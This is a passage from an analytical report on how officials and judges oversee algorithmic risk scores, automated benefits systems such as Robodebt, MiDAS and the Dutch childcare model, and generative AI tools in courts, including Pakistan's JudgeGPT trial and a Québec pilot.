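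Following the score automatically would have been a mistake in some of these cases. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and a low score. An investigator may have visited a family with a long record a few months earlier, so another visit might add little. A researcher who measured only how closely decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

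With the score available, the teams' notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to consider what had changed. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But word counts are an indirect measure of what people paid attention to. The study also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect, by reminding teams to think about the family's history.

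In Colorado, unlike in Allegheny, the tool may have reduced racial disparity in workers' decisions. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had just over 20 children.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They state in their abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. Their estimates for child harm do favour the combination, even with assumptions that helped the algorithm, but under plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the difference could easily be due to chance. The study supports keeping the teams in charge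 mainly because automation had no clear advantage and would probably have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software took eight facts, such as age and disability, from the person's registration. A caseworker supplied the other 16 answers after an interview, by choosing from fixed lists. Even if a person gave a long explanation of their main obstacle to finding work, the caseworker had to match it to one of 22 options.

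The software then put the person in one of three profiles. About two-thirds of people went into the second, which gave access to the most help. Around 30% went into the third, for which job centres had little to offer. The caseworker could accept the profile without giving a reason but had to justify changing it.

According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics showed that caseworkers changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases, and a later published figure was below 4%. Extreme automation bias may not explain these low rates, because many caseworkers were probably accepting profiles they had little faith in. An official government evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and feared trouble with supervisors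 if somebody later questioned a change.

The override rate also misses some disagreement, because a caseworker who thought a profile was wrong could choose different answers from the lists until the software produced another one. The records would show such a case as agreement, and some caseworkers did use their answers to influence the result. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, similarly concludes from interviews and other evidence that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how caseworkers oversaw the system.

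Even a careful caseworker would have struggled to tell which profile was correct. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two, and it later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified which personal data the system could use, and the government abolished it the following year.

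### Spain's assessments of domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police ask her a set of questions and enter her answers into a system called VioGén. It produces a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers check on her from time to time. At the highest, they may patrol near her home and monitor the man's movements.

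Officers can manually raise the risk level VioGén assigns if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). It is unclear whether the officials had newer data or were repeating the 2014 result. Either way, the figure describes an earlier version of the system, though people still use it to criticise the current one.

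The Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 out of 247, but 247 is the number of assessed women killed since 2007, and the review covered only 98 of them.

These deaths are the strongest reason to worry about VioGén, but they don't show that the scores were useless. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were classified as facing little risk. If the mix was similar in earlier years, women with low scores made up 85% of cases and 56% of the killings in the review. Women with higher scores would have been more than four times as likely to be killed, despite getting more protection. The comparison is rough because the cases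 come from different periods. But with so many women in the low categories, many of the deaths would occur among them even if the tool were fairly good.

The deaths also do not establish automation bias, which would require evidence that officers had good reason to raise a score but did not. Sanz Gallardo argues that the first result anchors the officer's view of the case, and that workload and standard procedures then discourage any change. Experiments elsewhere make this plausible, but Sanz Gallardo does not test it among Spanish police. A review of the 55 files could test it by checking what each officer knew at the time.

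The government introduced VioGén 2 in January 2025. The new version removed the "no risk" category, required police to enter more information and added personal protection plans for some women. In October 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). It isn't possible to tell from that percentage whether the ratings are too low without knowing what happened in the other 99% of cases.

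RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that in December the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) adds that the next government will have to implement the changes, which follow an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders. The new indicators may improve the scores, but they won't necessarily make officers more willing to disagree with a score.

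Police scores can also reach judges. Spanish judges can use VioGén results when they consider restraining orders. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes a separate partner-violence score that was designed for police but has been used by Basque courts since 2010. If the officer accepted the score without much thought, the judge may mistake it for the considered view of someone who met the victim.

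### Immigration officers and benefits officials

Much less public information is available about newer systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on the lists of AI uses that United States federal agencies must publish. One of the most controversial uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that Department of Homeland Security agents use to photograph a person and search a database for a match. The department, whose work includes immigration enforcement, also uses AI to sort tips and review mobile phone data.

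Unlike a bail score, which is a forecast, a match is already true or false. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research showing automation bias has used tasks with a knowable answer, like the cockpit experiments, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts. Agents might therefore defer to a match more readily than judges defer to a risk score, but this is a guess. The answer may depend on what an agent has to do when a match conflicts with the person's documents.

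By April 2026, the department had not posted the updated list due that month. Updated lists from some other departments record whether a system has safeguards such as testing, staff training and an appeal process. But none of the safeguards FedScoop describes would show how often officers reject a system's output, or what rejecting it involves.

The federal lists also leave out many benefits decisions, because state officials handle food stamps and unemployment claims. In Magesh and colleagues' trial in Colorado, unemployment officials could easily reject the model's draft questions, but the model did not recommend whether to pay a claim.

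### Why some officials almost never disagree

The available figures for courts and agencies differ enormously:

| Setting | What disagreeing requires | Decisions that matched the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin | A different order | About 75% |
| Child protection in Allegheny County | A supervisor's approval | 66% of calls with the mandatory label |
| Prisons in Catalonia | Validation by a second person | 96.8% |
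| Domestic violence in Spain | Raising the score by hand | About 95%, in a 2014 study |
| Job centres in Poland | A justification | Just over 99%, in early statistics |

The percentages measure different things, and only Dane County has a comparison with decisions by people who had not seen the advice. Still, the gap between Poland and Allegheny is too large to dismiss.

Lack of time is the explanation with the most experimental support, but it doesn't fit the table very well. Dane County's commissioner had only a few minutes for each hearing and still disagreed fairly often. The Colorado teams, who worked in an agency rather than a court, spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases.

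Another plausible reason officials seldom disagree with the scores is that disagreeing takes extra work, which fits Poland and Catalonia. But Allegheny's workers closed a third of the calls with the mandatory label, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. This may be because closing a call spares the agency an investigation, whereas a Spanish officer who raises a score commits the police to more patrols and checks. Needing approval might even make disagreeing easier, because the supervisor then shares the blame. No study in the table tested either idea.

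Judges also have more independence than caseworkers and usually have to give reasons whichever way they decide. A Polish caseworker had to give reasons only for disagreeing with the computer, and had a supervisor to worry about. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which making people accountable reduced automation bias, which might help judges whose decisions are public. But accountability could increase the bias if officials have to answer only for decisions that depart from the computer's recommendation. The reports of fear among Polish staff are consistent with this, as is Albright's finding that lenient recommendations protected Kentucky judges from blame, but neither is a direct test.

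Officials' access to information that the score leaves out may matter as much as any of these pressures. Dane County's commissioner heard from two lawyers, and Allegheny's workers heard a call that the model had not used. In Poland and Spain, the official interviewed the person and typed the answers into the system, so the score already reflected much of what the official had learned. Officials in that position have less reason to disagree with the score, and those with doubts can express them by changing an answer. Grimon and Mills think that keeping the new allegation out of Colorado's tool helped remind workers that their own judgment mattered, though they had no version that included the allegation for comparison.

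An agency could distinguish between some of these explanations fairly cheaply. It could require a random half of its caseworkers to justify every decision and the other half to justify only those that disagree with the software, then recheck a sample of cases from both groups to see which group caught more of the software's mistakes.

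## When human review was missing or nominal

A Polish caseworker who accepted the computer's profile had at least interviewed the person it described. In three benefits systems that went badly wrong, officials had less control over the result, and sometimes no official looked at the case. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, although people often cite all three as failures of AI. The other two applied fixed, human-written rules.

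| System | What it computed | Method | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Debts, from averaged income | Fixed rule | Mostly the software |
| MiDAS, Michigan, from 2013 | Fraud, from records that didn't match | Fixed rules | The software, with staff involved in some cases |
| Risk classification model, Netherlands, 2013–2019 | The risk that an application contained errors | Machine learning | Staff |

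### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpayments, compared those reports with the tax office's record of their pay. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, says it calculated debts by averaging when a difference remained unexplained. It spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

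Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits. She correctly reports that she earned nothing during that time.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

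The yearly total is correct in both columns, so nothing in the tax data looks wrong. But the woman seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

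Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Because the tax year doesn't match the academic year, students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within it.

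Before Robodebt, staff investigated only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches each year, because checking each one cost money. Robodebt made it cheap to pursue many more by shifting the work to recipients. A payslip or a call to the employer would have exposed the error in the example, but the recipient had to find the proof. The payslips could be several years old, because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) adds that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, which made it very hard to challenge.

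The Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

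The government stopped raising debts from income averaging alone in November 2019. In an order that month, the Federal Court found such a debt decision legally "irrational". Carney explains that the average gave no real evidence of what the person had earned in any particular fortnight. In 2023, Australian Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Royal Commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

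The Commission described the automation as "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. None of this required a system that learns or predicts. A caseworker applying the same rule by hand would also have billed the woman A$5,850. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had to find evidence of her actual fortnightly earnings before raising a debt.

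### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with other records, such as wages reported by employers. If the records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and failing to answer could lead to a finding of fraud without any staff member reviewing the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the system also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, the same mistake that Robodebt made over a longer period.

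MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Associated Press (2017) gives this as the error rate for cases that the computer system decided. Applying it to all 53,633 cases would give about 50,000 false accusations, but the state had not yet reviewed them all.

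The state's fuller review, completed in 2017, allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without staff. The fraud finding was wrong in 85% of the about 40,000 cases that the software decided alone. It was wrong in 44% of the about 22,600 cases with some human involvement, which is still a terrible error rate. Staff may well have prevented errors, but the cases that reached them could also have been different from the start.

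Some of these claimants may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, but a finding of fraud could bring a penalty of four times the overpayment, which the state collected from wages and tax refunds. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

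The agency still had trouble with fraud checks during the pandemic, even with more manual review. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site published by the Mackinac Center, describes a state audit covering January 2020 to December 2022. Staff had closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review. But the agency still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but for an honest claimant, waiting indefinitely for a human decision is much like being refused.

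### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, staff decided every application that the model selected. Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a government letter to parliament, explains that analysts gave the benefits office's risk model examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model calculated which combinations of facts best distinguished them. For example, it combined the number of people registered at an address with the number of children there, because two residents could be a parent and child or two adults without children. Each month, staff reviewed as many of the highest-risk applications as they had time for.

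Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't citizens. The officials who received the selected files got no information about why a score was high. They could check a parent's working hours or childcare contract, but they couldn't tell whether the parent's nationality had contributed to the file's selection.

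The review itself could ruin families. Until October 2019, the benefits office applied the law so strictly that if a document was missing, or parents hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution, staff could stop the whole benefit and demand back what the family had already received. Amnesty International reports that these repayments could easily reach tens of thousands of euros, and that parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. Families lost their homes, and some broke up under the strain. If parents accused of fraud owed more than €3,000, the office also assumed, without checking, that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments.

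The reviews were meant to correct the model, but they could also have made it worse. People on a fraud watchlist had every application reviewed by hand, and the results became new training examples. If staff rejected an application because of a trivial error, the model could learn to select more applications like it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who ran an experiment with civil servants after the scandal, present the scandal as an example of officials failing to override biased recommendations. The evidence of discrimination is strong, but the evidence that officials deferred to the model is much weaker. According to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's own study, the model selected nearly 93,000 applications for childcare or rent benefits. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them, so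 they didn't cut everything they received. The high rate might reflect trust in the model, or the model might have been fairly good at finding paperwork errors, which the rules punished far too harshly.

The study compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. That isn't very reassuring, because the office had also marked the comparison cases as high risk, so the study couldn't show whether a warning of any kind made staff more suspicious. The comparison group for rent benefits was also unsuitable because staff had often checked those people shortly before. The study didn't examine whether the individual decisions were correct.

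Much of the scandal didn't involve the model. Investigators used ordinary database searches to find parents involved in suspected fraud organised through childcare providers. Amnesty International describes another search in which a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. About 5,500 of the people the model selected are recognised victims, but 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward by 2021, so the model probably didn't select most of the people harmed.

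The Dutch data protection regulator nevertheless found serious wrongdoing in both the software and the investigations. According to Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog* (2020), its chairman said the "whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner". The regulator later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry warned that such an injustice could happen again, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

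### Four ways a human check fails

These failures had different causes and need different remedies, although asking for "a human in the loop" treats them as one problem. In Robodebt and many MiDAS cases, the main problem was that no human examined the evidence before the government accused someone. Australia made a similar mistake after Robodebt. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. The law had changed to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the automated system kept cancelling them without anyone doing so.

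Dutch staff examined each selected file but lacked the information to question its selection. Allegheny County's child protection workers also got scores without reasons, but they could check the family's records themselves. Access to the case file lets an official check a claim, but someone has to look at the selections as a group to see that a model is selecting too many foreigners. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax administration to plan tests of its automated selection tools, including whether they comply with European limits on automated decisions.

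Other reviewers understood the problem but lacked the authority to fix it. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, yet the scheme continued. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the software kept making the same error for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for publishing important tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. The same concern has come up over a program that calculates older Australians' level of care. A commentary in The New Daily (2026) argues that a person must have the power to override the program's results. This is a criticism of the design, not evidence that the results are wrong.

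The authority to overturn decisions is not enough if reviewers accept the same harsh rules. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld decisions against victims of the childcare benefits scandal and later reviewed its own conduct, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

All three systems also moved the burden of proof onto the citizen. A review can then fail even when the official has the time and power to do it properly, because a missing reply starts to count as evidence. Dutch law required staff to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. In Dienst Toeslagen's sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 221 people had not fully answered a request for information, but staff sent reminders to only 71 of them.

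Staff cut or stopped the benefit in well over half of the nearly 93,000 selected applications, but applicants filed only about 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. In the sample of 600, 67 people objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. That success rate is only a rough guide, because the sample wasn't designed to represent all applicants, but it suggests that many people who never objected could have won. It also suggests that a low number of complaints is poor evidence that an agency's decisions are right.

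## Judges who use generative AI for research and drafting

Mistakes in the text a language model gives a judge can be much harder to find than Robodebt's simple arithmetic mistake, which anyone with the right payslips could expose. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant replies that she stopped paying because the heating was broken all winter. A model that summarises the file has to choose which facts to include. If it leaves out her letters about the heating, a judge who reads only the summary will see an ordinary case of unpaid rent, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

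A generated draft ruling also comes with a justification, probably a well-written one, whereas a judge who reads a bail score still has to justify the decision and may notice while doing so that the justification is weak. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that language models will make opinions cheaper and often "zestier", but less deliberative. He also expects the public to become more cynical about judicial opinions to avoid being fooled.

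Often no later event could prove AI-generated text wrong. Court records eventually show whether a released defendant came to court, but nothing similar shows whether a judge interpreted a lease correctly. A higher court may reverse the ruling, but only if the losing side appeals, and appeal judges also disagree with each other.

The parties may not know that a judge used AI. A judge can paste part of a chatbot's answer into a ruling without leaving any sign of it, whereas a PSA report lists the result for each factor, so a defence lawyer can check it. Some judges disclose what they asked. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and published the exchange with his opinion. That let others criticise the method. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford calls it a mistake to treat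 chatbots as "a lookup engine for American English".

When judges don't disclose whether they used AI, others may have only a suspicion to examine. In a February 2026 election case, appeals judge Edith Jones questioned in a footnote whether lower-court judge Xavier Rodriguez had used AI improperly. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, argues that the article Jones cited did not support the insinuation.

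Judges' use of AI is already common. In a 2026 random-sample survey of US federal judges, about 60% of the 112 respondents reported using at least one AI tool in their work, and just over a fifth used one at least weekly. With so few responses, the 60% could be off by nine percentage points through chance alone, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Any such survey would also miss judges who use AI unknowingly. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned in its guidelines that some judges may use generative AI "without realizing it", because so many ordinary programs now include it.

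### Rulings with invented authorities

The best-known errors are rulings that cite nonexistent material. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out problems such as made-up quotations and nonexistent allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned his staff from using it for research and drafting. Wingate told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity, and that an early draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual checks.

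R Street Institute's *Due Processing* treats both cases as automation bias. That may be right about the intern and the clerk, who seem to have accepted text they could have checked. It fits Wingate's chambers less clearly because, by his account, the draft skipped the review that should have compared it with its sources. Warning people not to trust AI too much wouldn't prevent a skipped review, but requiring a citation check before docketing any ruling might.

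On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction and ordered that another judge take over the case, which concerned a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had also cited fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case. Such consequences are unusual. The R Street Institute points out that lawyers face sanctions for AI errors, while judges face few formal penalties. Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, argues that a judge's error is more serious than a lawyer's because a ruling becomes law and can affect later cases.

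The Canadian newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Québec judgment cited case law that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), this raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. An invented case is strong grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove where the text came from.

Invented cases are also the errors that outsiders are most likely to catch. If a draft cites only real cases but ignores the tenant's best argument, the ruling may look like an ordinary decision that she dislikes. The known mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how often AI causes judges to make mistakes, or what kinds.

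Legislators have also concentrated on visible errors. Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) describes a New York bill that would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings. Despite the headline, that prohibition would not stop a judge from signing an AI-generated opinion whose citations were all real.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Lists of errors can't show whether AI helps judges on the whole. The largest attempt to find out took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

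| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The first group is so large because the academy asked that more judges receive the full programme. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the answers against their sources.

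JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now several generations old. When a judge typed a question, the system searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and added the ten best-matching passages, each about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, to the question. The model then wrote an answer with footnotes that linked to the passages. Hidden instructions limited it to citing cases it had received. This makes invented cases less likely and easier to spot. It does much less about omissions, because if the keyword search misses the leading precedent, the judge won't learn from the footnotes that it exists.

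Some of the main results come from comparing judges whom the researchers randomly assigned to different groups. The others come from comparing districts where many judges had the tool with districts where few did, because court statistics were available only for whole districts.

| Outcome | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent by week 40 | More than 200 per judge with targeted training, fewer than 50 with generic training | Randomly assigned judges |
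| Judges who call themselves frequent users of generative AI | 13 points above the control group's 55% | Randomly assigned judges who answered a survey |
| Later judgments rated better than earlier ones | About 59% with targeted training, 42% in the control group | Randomly assigned judges who submitted judgments |
| Cases resolved | 6.3% more in a district with median exposure than in one with none | Districts |
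| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | Less than 1% lower for a similar difference in exposure | Districts |

The effect of training on use is the most reliable of these results, because the system recorded every login and prompt. Judges who took only the generic course had the same tool but used it little. Access alone was still enough to make judges more supportive of AI in judging, as support rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale in both groups with access.

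As the control group's 55% shows, the study measures the effect of adding a specialised tool to whatever the judges were already using, rather than the effect of having AI compared with having none. Only about a quarter of participants knew any language model when the study began, but ChatGPT and similar tools were spreading quickly.

### Whether the courts resolved more cases

The 6.3% figure is the study's most quoted result and requires the most careful interpretation. Mehmood and colleagues tested whether districts where a larger share of judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024 closed more cases that year, compared with their own earlier records. The estimate implies that a district where a fifth of the judges had the tool closed 1,848 more cases in the year than it would have with none, which is 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

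The researchers assigned individual judges at random, but a district's share was not fully random because it also depended on how many of the district's judges had volunteered for the programme. A district with many volunteers might have been about to speed up anyway, perhaps because it had an energetic chief judge. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with higher and lower shares looked similar beforehand and had followed similar paths since 2021, which makes that explanation less likely. But they had only one year of results after the training began, and a second wave of judges received the tool that autumn, which makes the comparison less clear.

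The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each must have closed about 32% more cases, or roughly 36 more than the participants' monthly average of 115. Yet judges with targeted training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week, or 22 a month. A judge can reuse a good template many times, and colleagues may have copied it, but more than one extra case per prompt is hard to believe. Some of the increase probably has another cause.

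Treated judges did not report working longer hours, which the researchers take as evidence that the tool made them more productive. They also estimate that it saved the courts about $38.50 for every dollar spent, but this depends on the 6.3% increase. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the saving would be under $4 per dollar.

Closing cases faster would be no benefit if the decisions got worse. Appeals were rare, at about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the small decline is only suggestive because it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes at once. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts. The researchers can't yet count how often higher courts reverse the decisions, because such appeals can take several years. Few people may challenge a decision even when it is wrong, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.

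### The quality of the judgments

To get an earlier indication of quality, Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 judgments from before and after the training. The judges submitted these for their courses, so they may not be typical of court judgments. The main analysis of writing quality covers only 259 judges. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small language model, to compare earlier and later judgments by the same judge and choose the better one based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning.

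Two Pakistani lawyers then assessed 90 pairs each without knowing which judgment was which. Their combined view matched the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%). This suggests the model was a reasonable substitute for a lawyer reading the same texts. But the lawyers and the model compared the judgments with each other, not with the evidence in the case, so their assessments would not have revealed that the tenant's letters were missing. A language model might also favour prose that another language model had polished.

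The improvement in quality may be due to chance. It is significant only at the 10% level, and a more cautious test gives a p-value of 0.19. The length and readability of judgments hardly changed, and the researchers found no sign of increased bias in how judges wrote about women or religion.

Less encouragingly, judges who used JudgeGPT cited roughly three fewer statutes and precedents per judgment than the control group's average of 7.4. Mehmood and colleagues report no significant fall, which is true for each training group separately. But the more cautious test, which considers both groups together, suggests that a difference this large would be unusual if the tool had no effect (p = 0.04). The judges may have written more concisely or supported their decisions with less law.

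### What judges asked the tool to do

Because JudgeGPT ran on the researchers' own platform, they could read the judges' prompts, which almost no other study of judges has been able to do. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted help writing or formatting it. In the remaining fifth, judges delegated substantive judgment by asking the model to assess what the right decision was, produce the reasoning, or write an order without much input from them.

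Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. This fairly describes most prompts, but judges sent about 270,000 of them, and if a fifth asked the tool to do some of the judging, that would be about 54,000 requests. The logs don't show how many of the answers ended up in a ruling. A judge might have wanted a second opinion on a decision already made, or might have copied the answer.

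Requests for information may also cause harm. A judge who asks whether broken heating excuses a tenant from paying rent is asking for an explanation of the law, but the answer may decide the case.

Targeted training shifted judges' use of AI away from open-ended legal questions and towards improving and summarising text. It also made them more likely to decide before asking AI for help carrying out the decision. The course had presented improving and summarising text as valuable, low-risk uses. That seems right for correcting a judge's own prose but more doubtful for summaries, because omissions are hard to spot.

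### The pilot in Québec

A smaller trial in Canada kept AI further from the decision. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants inside Microsoft Teams for 14 weeks, from December 2025 to March 2026. One helped with writing, another translated, and others answered questions about particular laws, such as the Criminal Code. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reported at the launch that judges could get help with draft judgments but not with deliberation or decisions. The court's rules also barred judges from using the assistants for the final drafting of judgments.

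The court chose 22 of its 42 volunteers, partly at random, to get a mix of districts, subjects and levels of comfort with technology. It divided them into three groups. One had access throughout, another lost it before the end, and the third started late. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants, with weekly meetings and individual help, took too much work.

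The 19 judges who answered the final survey mostly liked the assistants. Seventeen found the tools' limitations understandable and manageable, and 16 thought AI compatible with judging under clear rules, but only 12 recommended a wider rollout. Judges used the assistants most for revising and rewriting text (89%). About half used them for legal research, where they complained that the quality of specialised answers varied.

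These answers come from volunteers who got a great deal of support, and they describe how judges felt about the tool. In the Colorado unemployment trial, officials liked a language model that made no difference to their work. The Québec court had no control group, so it could not have detected whether its tool also made no difference. Comparing its three groups can't make up for the missing control group, because each had only six or seven judges in the final survey.

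The court tested each assistant directly with ten questions its own staff had written. The testers could ask a follow-up when the first answer was incomplete. The test therefore measured how well an assistant performs when someone notices that something is missing, but a busy judge might not notice.

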